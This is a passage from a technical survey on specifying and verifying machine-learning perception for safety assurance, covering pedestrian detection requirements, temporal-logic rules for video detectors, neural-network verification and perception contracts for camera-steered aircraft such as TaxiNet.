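Suppose a detector misses 7% of pedestrians in single images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive images, or one second of video, is about 3 in a trillion. If they are completely dependent, the detector misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image. Both detectors satisfy the limit on single misses, so the separate requirement on sequences of five images is important for safety, and so is whether its limit is 1% or 3%.

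### Requiring the detector to see what people can see

SMIRK's requirements specify that the detector must work whatever the pedestrian's pose, size or appearance, but not how much an image may deteriorate before a miss becomes excusable. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) proposes using human performance as the reference, so that a change to an image that does not affect a person's answer should not affect the component's answer either. This justifies the size of the permitted change, whereas the radius in a local-robustness proof has no such justification.

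Hu and colleagues measure the change on a scale from 0 to 1, written Δ. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus the picture's visual information fidelity, an existing measure of image quality that tracks human opinion much better than differences between pixels do. They then define two requirements for each type of change, such as frost or blur:

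- Correctness-preservation: the component's accuracy on all changed images with Δ ≤ t_c is at least its accuracy on the original images.
- Prediction-preservation: the share of answers that stay the same, over all changed images with Δ ≤ t_p, is at least the share that stay the same under the very smallest changes.

The limits t_c and t_p come from an experiment with about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. Hu and colleagues used eight types of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, selected with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. For each type they took 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs, and five people judged every picture. They then sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost,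 t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested, all state of the art at the time, met the requirements at 95% confidence. Those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, came close, losing 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the range that people tolerate. Those trained on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 8 points.

The small shortfalls are weak evidence that the ImageNet classifiers are worse than the requirement. For ResNet50 under random noise, the estimated shortfall was 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so the true value could easily have been zero. The rule that Hu and colleagues use fails a component unless testing shows that it meets the requirement, which is appropriate for a safety case. A component that only just meets the requirement will therefore usually fail.

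Engineers can check prediction-preservation on unlabelled pictures, but, as with local robustness, a component can satisfy it while giving the same wrong answer every time. Correctness-preservation has a similar problem because it compares the component's performance on changed pictures with its own performance on the originals. In an example Hu and colleagues use to illustrate the definition, ResNet50 meets the requirement by recognising one original picture in three and one changed picture in three. An assurance case would therefore need a separate limit on the component's errors with the original pictures.

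The human limits depend on the conditions of the experiment. A driver can look at the road for longer than a fifth of a second and may recognise a car in a much worse picture, so the limits may be lenient. They also apply only to one task and one kind of picture. For frost, t_c was 0.84 for the ImageNet photographs but 0.61 for CIFAR-10. A team that wanted to extend SMIRK to frosty mornings would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians on country roads. The result could support the claim that the detector does not become less accurate in frost that people can still see through.

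### What these requirements leave open

An error rate or a human reference turns a vague aim into something engineers can measure. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for the remaining doubt about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. This doubt can concern the evidence, the reasoning that connects it to the claim, the claim itself, or whether the argument will still hold in a few years.

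The evidence for SMIRK is uncertain, partly because of the number of independent tests and partly because the images come from a simulated world that contains only what somebody scripted. The inference from 93% to "safe enough" is also uncertain. A data set can become out of date as people start to wear or ride things that were not in it.

Doubt about the claim itself comes from what Burton and Herd call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Burton's example is the requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road. To make it usable, engineers have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

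SMIRK's developers specified the distance and, apart from the confusion over 1% and 3%, the number of misses. They restricted "pedestrian" to upright people, so the specification doesn't cover someone who has fallen over in the road. They set no separate limit for people who are partly outside the picture, and SMIRK missed 226 of 1,031 of them with the anomaly detector on.

A human reference partly fills this gap by using people's judgement where a definition is missing. But it applies to changes in a picture, and SMIRK missed the construction worker in clear, unaltered pictures. Burton argues that measured failure rates will usually not be enough, and that engineers also need to understand which inputs cause the failures. Splitting the results by type of pedestrian is a simple way to start, and here it shows a problem that is not visible in the overall rate.

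### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is one of two international documents that cover specifications of this kind for road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, and explicitly includes those caused by an insufficient specification. A detector that ignores people lying in the road is therefore a safety problem under this standard, even if its requirements permit it to ignore them.

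According to Burton, ISO 21448 requires developers to set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, along with validation targets, which are measurable values that help show the criterion is met. Developers can then divide these among subsystems such as perception. The SMIRK team followed a draft of the standard, in which developers first test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. The 2022 edition was still current in 2026, though ISO had a working draft of its successor by July.

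ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024, after the work on SMIRK. It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. Its chapter on requirements covers defining the range of inputs more precisely, restricting output errors, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Another chapter covers requirements on data sets, and a section covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in an assurance case. SMIRK's chain from hazard to training images contains most of these elements, though its thresholds have the weakest justification.

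ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full International Standard. ISO has marked it for revision and is preparing a two-part International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the vocabulary, and Part 2 will contain the general requirements. Both parts were at an early stage in autumn 2026, so a developer writing a detector specification then had to work from ISO/PAS 8800.

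## Object detection in driving video

SMIRK's developers could count the pedestrians their detector missed because the simulator recorded where each one stood. A car on a real road has no such record, but some of a detector's mistakes show up in its output. If the detector reports a cyclist in one frame, a pedestrian in the same place in the next, and a cyclist again after that, at least one report is wrong. Engineers can tell this without defining a cyclist in pixels.

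Inconsistent object classification can be dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022), different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path.

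### A rule about consecutive frames

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), introduced in 2018, is a formal language for writing rules about an object detector's detections. Each detection has an object number, a class such as "cyclist", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a box in the image. Signal temporal logic describes a fixed set of quantities over time, but the number of objects in a video keeps changing. TQTL therefore adds the quantifiers "for every object in this frame" and "for some object in this frame". It can also store a frame's number, so a formula can compare an object's confidence at two times.

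Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application for the logic, give an example equivalent to this:

for every frame x and every object i in x: if class(i, x) = cyclist and p(i, x) > 0.7, then for every frame y from x + 1 to x + 5: class(i, y) = cyclist and p(i, y) > 0.6.

Here p is the detector's confidence. Once the detector reports a cyclist with fairly high confidence, it must keep reporting that cyclist, with only slightly less confidence, for the next five frames.

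The table applies this rule to six frames from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. The object detector SqueezeDet produced the reports, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues numbered the objects by hand. In frame 0 the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence of 0.75, so the rule applies to the next five frames. The last two columns show a relaxed rule, which also accepts a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 if the centre of its box is within 40 pixels of the cyclist's position in frame 0.

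| Frame | Report for the cyclist's number | Original rule | Pedestrian reported nearby | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyclist, 0.57 | Violated | None | Violated |
| 2 | Pedestrian, 0.65 | Violated | 0.65, 37 pixels away | Satisfied |
| 3 | Cyclist, 0.59 | Violated | 0.72, 18 pixels away | Satisfied |
| 4 | Pedestrian, 0.80 | Violated | 0.80, 23 pixels away | Satisfied |
| 5 | Cyclist, 0.62 | Satisfied | 0.68, 30 pixels away | Satisfied |

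TQTL also gives each result a numerical score. A confidence of 0.57 against a limit of 0.6 scores −0.03, a wrong class scores minus infinity, and a rule about every frame gets the score of its worst frame. The original rule therefore scores minus infinity here, and the relaxed one scores −0.03. With a limit of 0.55, the relaxed rule would have passed.

Fainekos and colleagues found a similar fault elsewhere in KITTI. In frames 84 and 85 of one recording, SqueezeDet's output changed from a cyclist to a pedestrian in the same position. Arizona State University's granted patent, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, states that the same data satisfy the relaxed rule.

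Fainekos and colleagues allow engineers to relax the rule if the vehicle's motion-prediction software can handle a cyclist who is briefly labelled a pedestrian. If that software always predicts walking pace for pedestrians, the relaxed rule permits the same error as in the earlier example of the electric scooter.

The limits of 0.7, 0.6 and five frames also need a justification. A poster from a related research project, CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, still lists as a question how many frames a detector may misclassify an object for. Engineers could derive an answer from the planner. At 25 frames per second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in five frames, and they could calculate whether the planner can tolerate a wrong class for that long.

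The rule also depends on the object numbers. In frame 4, the box with the cyclist's number is half as wide as in frame 3. It matches a pedestrian, probably the rider, that the detector had reported inside the cyclist's box, so the number seems to have moved to the pedestrian's box. In a vehicle, tracking software would assign the numbers, and its mistakes would look like the detector's. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest instead matching boxes that overlap and have the same class, which works if the frame rate is high enough.

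### Objects that disappear

An object can vanish from the reports for good reasons, because it leaves the view or moves behind something. TQTL has no means of describing overlap, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). STPL treats each box as a set of points, and a formula can require that two boxes intersect or that one covers a given share of the other. One of their rules is, in simplified form:

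for every frame x and every object i in x: if p(i, x) is high, i is far from the edges of the image, and i is missing from frame x + 1, then the box of some other object overlaps the box of i.

They used this rule to check the human-made labels in KITTI's tracking recordings, treating the labels as if they were a detector's output. They found inconsistent use of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to flag three frames where a car had gone from "partly" to "largely" occluded within a single frame.

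These are annotation errors, so they provide no evidence about any detector. They matter to an assurance case because every error rate on real video is calculated by comparing a detector's output with labels like these. The flagged frames are defeaters for the claim that the labels are accurate.

A rule can also refer to earlier frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require that a car approaching in the current frame was present, and further away, in the previous one. In nuScenes, another driving dataset, they found a car that was visible to the camera but had no lidar points and no label. One frame later it had both. The rule identifies the miss in the first frame, but only because the car is labeled in the second.

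### Rules that a silent detector satisfies

A detector that never reports anything satisfies every rule described so far, because each rule constrains only reported objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues exclude this case with an assumption they state for most of their rules: "Object detector always detects objects."

A detector can also pass a rule because the rule's condition is never met. If SqueezeDet's confidence in frame 0 had been 0.69 instead of 0.75, the cyclist rule would never have applied, and all six frames would have passed. One STPL rule restricts what may happen after the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8. The same six frames satisfy it, but only because no pedestrian detection has a confidence that high. An assurance case that cites a pass therefore has to state how often the rule's condition was met. A detector that wrongly labels the cyclist a pedestrian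 in every frame is also consistent.

Comparing two sources can expose some of these misses. *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* uses TQTL to test detectors against each other in fog and poor light. If only one detector reports a person, the test records a disagreement. Engineers could compare a camera with lidar in the same way. The comparison cannot reveal a person whom both sources miss.

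These rules support the component-level claim that a detector's outputs are stable across a sequence. They give little support to the claim that the detector finds pedestrians, for which SMIRK's team needed labelled images. But the rules can be checked without ground truth, and *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, which compares YOLO and SqueezeDet, gives this as a reason to use them alongside ordinary error rates.

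A vehicle can also check these formulas while driving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a runtime monitor for TQTL and its spatial extensions, connected to the driving simulator CARLA. Such a monitor can report a violation as soon as it happens, but it needs all five frames to confirm that a cyclist's reports satisfied the rule. The formulas must also be simple enough to check in time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that checking arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and they identify a restricted set that a computer can check in polynomial time.

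Monitoring does not prove properties of the network, because a monitor checks only the video it receives. A proof has to cover images that nobody has recorded, so engineers still need to define the object.

### A stop sign defined by another network

The specification networks that Xie, Kersting and Neider propose in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* can supply such a definition. Suppose a network f converts camera images into driving commands, and a specification network g has learned to recognise stop signs. The property is:

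for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

To prove that network f outputs "decelerate" whenever network g outputs "yes" for the same image, a tool searches for a counterexample. A proof covers all images, including those that look like noise.

Xie, Kersting and Neider did not test this driving example. They ran 2,200 verification tasks on classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with these results:

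| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f answers c | Counterexamples, and one task out of time | Proved in all 50 tasks |
| If an image resembles the training data and f answers c, f is confident | Counterexamples in all 1,000 tasks | Counterexamples in all 1,000 tasks |
| f and g, with different structures, give nearly the same scores | Counterexamples in all 50 tasks | Counterexamples in all 50 tasks |

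The 50 successful proofs used tiny networks and pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. The network f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and g had three of 5 each. The traffic-sign networks in the 2025 competition were far larger, but those tasks covered only small regions around single pictures, whereas these proofs cover every possible picture and two networks at once.

Xie, Kersting and Neider believe the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because of the low resolution. Another possible explanation is that the specification network outputs "no" for every image, which would satisfy the property whatever f does, just as a detector that detects nothing satisfies the cyclist rule. A network with 5 neurons in each layer could plausibly learn to do this when it has to pick out one sign from many. Xie et al. give no accuracy figures for the specification networks, so a reviewer would have to ask for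 them.

The property about confidence addresses a different gap, the lack of a description of realistic images. Here g is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical images. It reconstructs unusual images badly, so the property covers only images that g reconstructs closely. All the digit classifiers violated the property, and the published counterexamples resemble digits. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled a real digit. Developers can learn more from a failure on a recognisable picture, so the method is already useful for finding faults.

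### Testing the definition separately

A proof of this kind shows only that two trained networks agree. If g misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, f may miss it too. Xie, Kersting and Neider recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different structure. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but nothing rules them out.

A proof can still make testing more efficient. If f is proved to decelerate whenever g recognises a stop sign, then f can ignore a sign only when g misses it. If tests show that g misses at most 1 in 1,000 signs, the same limit applies to f and to every other network proved against g. A regulator could therefore test one public reference network thoroughly instead of testing every manufacturer's network from scratch. The limit holds only for the conditions and cameras in those tests, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its own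 images are similar enough to the test images.

A practical weakness of this reply is that the solver has to analyse g as well as f, so g must be small, but a trustworthy definition of a stop sign probably requires a large network. If g is small enough to verify, it is probably also small enough to run in the car. The vehicle could then brake whenever g detects a stop sign, which provides the same guarantee without any proof about f. The proof would save the computing power needed to run g but would not make the vehicle any safer.

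Engineers could also define an object through simpler concepts. The method allows several specification networks in one property, so one could recognise an octagon, another the colour red and a third the word "STOP". People can check each concept more easily than a complete definition of the object, and a counterexample shows which concepts were present. A vision-language model, which learns to match images with text, could supply many such concepts from written descriptions. But it would be a much larger unverified model, so the assurance case would need evidence that it recognises each concept reliably in road scenes.

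### A pedestrian defined by a simulator

A simulator offers a definition that does not depend on another network's judgement. It draws a pedestrian because someone set the number of pedestrians to one and chose a position, so the correct answer is known before the image exists. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this to state correctness directly. Let s be the simulator's settings, g(s) the image it produces and p the perception component, which has to recover the settings from the image. The property is:

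for every setting s: the difference between p(g(s)) and s is at most ε.

Seshia and colleagues' earlier condition requires only that similar scenes receive similar answers, so a detector that always reports an empty road satisfies it but violates the CAMUS property whenever s contains a pedestrian. The CAMUS property also covers every position the simulator allows, while SMIRK's tests covered 616 runs for each figure.

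The tolerance ε links perception to planning. A proof of the property would guarantee the kind of error bound that the braking rule's 2-metre margin depends on. Girard-Satabin and colleagues would verify the perception component once and redo only the planner's proof when, for example, the traffic rules change.

The property has to leave out settings that nobody could recover from the image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that different settings may produce the same image as long as the property has a tolerance, but this is true only if the settings differ by no more than 2ε. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van could be anywhere behind it, or absent, so no network can satisfy the property for all of those settings. Engineers could restrict the property to people the simulator calculates are at least partly visible, but the planner then has to deal with the hidden ones.

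The example in *CAMUS* is far simpler than a real road scene. Its simulator is a short program that places white pixels, representing obstacles, on a black square. A network with two hidden layers must advise a change of direction exactly when a white pixel is in the bottom half. A square of 9 by 9 pixels has 2⁸¹ possible images, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a proof would cover far more images than testing could. The 2019 abstract announces such a proof, but the paper leaves the results to a later version.

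Even a successful proof would reveal little about realistic simulators, because the possible images in this example are easy to describe, with every pixel either 0 or 1. For a street scene, engineers would have to translate the software that draws light, shadows and surfaces into constraints a solver can handle, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues had not yet found a convenient way to do so. Researchers working on camera-steered aircraft have instead trained generative networks to produce the images, because verification tools can already analyze neural networks.

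When a proof relies on a simulator, the simulator's definition of a pedestrian also becomes the assurance case's definition. If SMIRK's simulator had been part of such a proof, "pedestrian" would have meant one of eight upright figures. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require simulated images to look like real ones and to be sufficiently varied. In an assurance case, each requirement becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

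To test the first claim, engineers could photograph real scenes, measure the positions of the objects, enter those positions into the simulator, and compare the detector's outputs on the real and simulated images. To test the second, they could check how many situations recorded on the road the simulator can reproduce. Both checks rely on samples, so the claim about real roads would again be stated as an error rate.

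## Aircraft steered by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network used in an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. From each camera picture, TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance to the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A controller steers according to these two estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

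The safety property is short. With cte for the true cross-track error and he for the true heading error, it is:

at all times: |cte| ≤ 8 metres and |he| ≤ 35 degrees.

The first half of the property requires the aircraft to stay on the taxiway. The second half limits its angle because an aircraft at a steeper angle is hard to steer back. Like the emergency-braking formula of Seshia and colleagues, the property does not refer to pixels.

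This is a property of the whole system, but TaxiNet's developers need to know how accurate the network's estimates must be. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that connect the system property to the accuracy of the estimates. A direct proof would need a model of every picture the camera could take, so each method replaces the camera, and often the network too, with something simpler.

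### A Markov model of the network's mistakes

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and sorted the headings into left, straight (within about 12 degrees of the centreline) and right. The confusion matrix counts how often TaxiNet gave each estimate for each true heading. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability, shown in brackets.

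| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

These probabilities can be used in a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. To keep the example small, suppose the controller steers by heading alone. It turns right if TaxiNet estimates "left", turns left if TaxiNet estimates "right", and otherwise goes straight. Each turn moves the aircraft from one heading to the next. If an aircraft already heading right turns right, its heading exceeds 35 degrees, which counts as an error.

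| Current heading | Next: straight | Next: left | Next: right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.107 |

An aircraft that starts straight has a 0.304 chance of heading right after one decision. The chance of an error within two decisions is therefore 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3.3%. Repeating the calculation gives 10% within four decisions and 28% within ten.

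The full model also divides the cross-track error into five bands, and its controller uses both estimates. An aircraft that drifts to the right often gets a correct estimate of its offset, which can make up for a wrong estimate of its heading. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, multiplying out the published probabilities gives a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions and a 1.7% chance of exceeding 35 degrees. The tool PRISM automates such calculations and took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 steps. The network's size does not affect the calculation, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

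In an assurance case, this result supports a claim that the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of decisions is below a stated figure. A reviewer can compare this system-level error rate directly with a safety target, which isn't possible with a component-level figure such as "TaxiNet gets 70% of headings right".

The calculation assumes that TaxiNet's mistakes in successive pictures are independent once the aircraft's position is known. SMIRK's misses clustered strongly, and TaxiNet's mistakes may do the same. In the small example, an error within two decisions requires TaxiNet to estimate "left" wrongly twice. If one shadow caused both mistakes, the chance of such an error could be as high as 10.7% instead of 3.3%, even though the confusion matrix would be the same.

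Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the 11,108 pictures represent the conditions in use and that those conditions never change. A change in lighting is enough to break this assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives extracts from TaxiNet's confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. If the rows are the true positions, as in the earlier study, the extracts show that TaxiNet recognised an aircraft that was centred and heading straight in 91% of bright pictures but only 44% of dark ones. In most of the other dark pictures, it estimated that the aircraft was heading left, so a controller that steers by heading would turn right by mistake more than half the time. The paper's method looks for a limit on the chance of an error at the next step. This limit must still hold after each step, whichever of several sets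 of transition probabilities applies.

The probabilities are also estimates from a sample. TaxiNet never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 pictures, but this shows only, at 95% confidence, that the error occurs in fewer than about one in 700 pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but the tool could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data, which made little difference in the one case where they could compare.

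They reduced the risk with a runtime guard that rejected any picture producing a pattern of neuron values linked to large errors (more than 1 metre or 5 degrees). They found these patterns with the tool Prophecy. The guard rejected 18% of the pictures, and accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for offset. In the same three-decision calculation, the chance of leaving the taxiway fell from 0.9% to 0.4%.

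The system takes another picture after each rejection and stops after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each picture is an independent draw, so ten rejections in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. But if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too, and the system will stop far more often than the model predicts.

### Conditions generated from the controller

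A second study by the same group drops the probabilities. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, let the network give any estimate at all and calculated which estimates it must avoid. They proceeded as follows:

1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states, with three bands for the offset (left, centre and right) and three for the heading. The centre band reaches 2.7 metres either side of the centreline.
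2. They checked the model with perfect estimates. It never reached an error, so any remaining error must come from perception.
3. They allowed arbitrary estimates and found every sequence that leads to an error.
4. They worked backwards from each error to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and ruled out the estimates that did not.

The resulting assumption about the network is the weakest one that guarantees the modelled aircraft's safety. It excludes an estimate only if the system would be unsafe with it.

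From the assumption, an algorithm extracts separate conditions for each true position. One of them, with cte and he as the true values, is:

if 2.7 ≤ cte < 8 and 11.66 < he ≤ 35, then the estimate is "centre, heading right", "right of centre, straight" or "right of centre, heading right".

All three estimates make the controller turn left, the only safe command for an aircraft that is on the right and still heading right. The condition requires only enough accuracy for the controller to steer safely, so TaxiNet may estimate that the aircraft is on the centreline when it is 7 metres away, provided that its heading estimate is correct.

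The modelled aircraft can reach seven combinations of position and heading, and six of them restrict the estimate. The last column of the table combines Păsăreanu and colleagues' published error rates for TaxiNet, assuming that errors in offset and heading are independent.

| True position | What the estimate must make the controller do | How often TaxiNet's estimate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right of centre, heading right | Turn left | 26% |
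| Right of centre, straight | Anything except turn right | 12% |
| Centre, heading right | Anything except turn right | 10% |
| Left of centre, heading left | Turn right | 3% |
| Left of centre, straight | Anything except turn left | 1.4% |
| Centre, heading left | Anything except turn left | 0.2% |

TaxiNet therefore does not satisfy its specification. It fails most often on the right-hand side, so a developer could collect more training images from there. Overall accuracy would not show this, because harmless mistakes count as much in it as mistakes that take the aircraft off the taxiway.

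Like the control envelopes for collision avoidance, these conditions are provably sufficient for safety in the modelled system, which supports the claim that they are the right requirements. Nobody has proved that TaxiNet or any other network satisfies them. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible because it would require modelling the camera and everything in front of it. Developers can instead test the conditions on labelled images.

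The model of the aircraft is also coarse. With three bands, one wrong command can move the aircraft from the right-hand band straight off the taxiway. The method does allow finer divisions. With 101 bands for the offset, the controller and aircraft together have 92,709 states, and generating the assumption took 82 seconds.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how far the estimate may be from the truth. It assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of acceptable estimates, and an argument for safety then has two steps:

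- Correctness: if every estimate lies in M(s), the system never violates its safety property.
- Conformance: for every true state s and every environmental condition in a stated range, the network's estimate lies in M(s).

In a simplified model of a taxiing aircraft, the controller steers back towards the centre whenever the estimated offset is more than 1 metre. Otherwise, the aircraft may drift by up to 0.5 metres before the next estimate. The contract requires the estimate to be within 2 metres of the true offset. If the true offset is more than 3 metres, the estimate is more than 1 metre, so the aircraft moves back. If the true offset is 3 metres or less, the aircraft can drift to 3.5 metres at most. An aircraft that starts within 3.5 metres therefore stays there, inside the 8-metre limit. The same argument works for any error up to 6.5 metres.

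The correctness step involves no images or neural network, so engineers can use established tools for proving properties of control systems. Conformance is harder to prove. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove a perception contract, because it is not an input-output property of the network. The contract refers to the true state s, which the network never receives, so a faster solver would not help.

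Developers therefore test conformance on images for which they know the true state, either from a simulator or from instruments in a controlled experiment. As with the braking planner's 2-metre margin, the safety argument then combines a proof with an error rate. The contract can still improve on a single error limit, for example by allowing larger errors far from the runway, where there is time to correct them, and requiring smaller ones close to touchdown.

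### Finding safe light for a landing

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used contracts to find the lighting in which a camera-guided aircraft can land. In the simulation, the aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground, and descends at 10 metres per second along a slope of 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each picture, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and direction from them. The safety property requires the aircraft to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and the aircraft has to break off the approach if it leaves them.

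The team varied two conditions, the strength of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as normal) and the angle of the sun to the runway (from −0.1 to 0.6 radians). Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, and record the estimate for each.
2. Fit a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
3. Calculate every path the aircraft could follow if its estimates varied freely within the contract.
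4. If some paths leave the boxes, divide the starting area into smaller parts, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and start again.

If all the paths from some part of the starting area leave the boxes, the algorithm reports a counterexample instead. For one starting area, it took 12 rounds to find a contract and a range of lighting for which it could prove the aircraft safe. For another, it reported a set of starting positions and lighting conditions as unsafe, and all 30 simulated landings from that set violated the property.

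The safe range has an irregular shape that an engineer would be unlikely to guess. The algorithm removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region of nearly normal light with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, it kept a region of dim light between 0.4 and 0.6, where the sun made up for the lack of ambient light. An operational design domain that only required "good light" would include the conditions with glare and exclude the usable dim ones.

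The contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. Li and colleagues aimed for a true share of at least 90%, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gave them 99.9% confidence that the measured share exceeded the true one by no more than one percentage point. Strictly, the bound applies to a contract chosen before sampling, but they fitted theirs to the same samples, so a reviewer would ask for a test on new ones.

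In 30 simulated landings within the safe range, 98.6% of the estimates satisfied the contract. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so about 14 per landing violated it, while the proof assumes that none do. All 30 landings still stayed inside the boxes, and only one left the set of paths the team had calculated. This is presumably because later estimates usually correct an isolated bad one, a kind of recovery the proof does not cover.

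The claim that the aircraft lands safely within this range therefore rests mainly on the simulated landings. Thirty successes in 30 attempts show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence, and that bound is far too high for an aircraft. The contract better supports a claim about where to set the limits of the operational design domain. When the team simulated ten landings in the lighting that the algorithm had removed, eight violated the property.

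They applied the same method to a racing drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and poor light. They lowered the target to 70% because the drone's position estimates were so sensitive to conditions. All 20 simulated flights succeeded inside the range that the algorithm had marked as safe, and 19 of 20 failed outside it. Both studies took place in simulators, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if real conditions have the same distribution as the samples.

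### Generating the picture from the position

Conformance becomes provable if the true state is an input. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed to achieve this by joining the network f to a simulator. A simpler model of the camera, G, can take the simulator's place. The contract is then:

for every state s and every variation z: f(G(s, z)) lies in M(s).

Here z stands for whatever changes the picture without changing the aircraft's position, such as marks on the runway.

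Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, set out to check a property of this kind for a car. Their network estimates the distance to a lane marking from a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white picture. They required the estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true distance. They also trained a second network to draw the picture from the distance and the car's angle. They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells, and for each cell their tool looks for a proof that the requirement holds or a counterexample. A counterexample is a distance and an angle that a developer can reproduce.

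Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, went on to a closed-loop property. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) They studied a network that steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second, using pictures from a camera on its right wing. It works with greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's offset p and heading θ. The steering angle is then:

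φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

These pictures come from a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. The generator produces a picture for a given offset and heading, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The generator also takes two inputs between −1 and 1 that account for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the steering network reduces the inputs from 128 pixels to four numbers.

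The proof divides all offsets and headings into cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculates the range of steering angles that the network could produce, and the equations of motion give the cells that the aircraft could reach next. Suppose the aircraft is about 2 metres from the centre and parallel to it, and the network's estimates range from 1.5 to 2.5 metres and from −2 to 2 degrees over all the pictures the generator can draw. The steering angle then lies between −2.7 and −0.2 degrees, so the aircraft turns towards the centre for every one of these pictures. A cell is safe if no chain of reachable cells leads from it off the runway.

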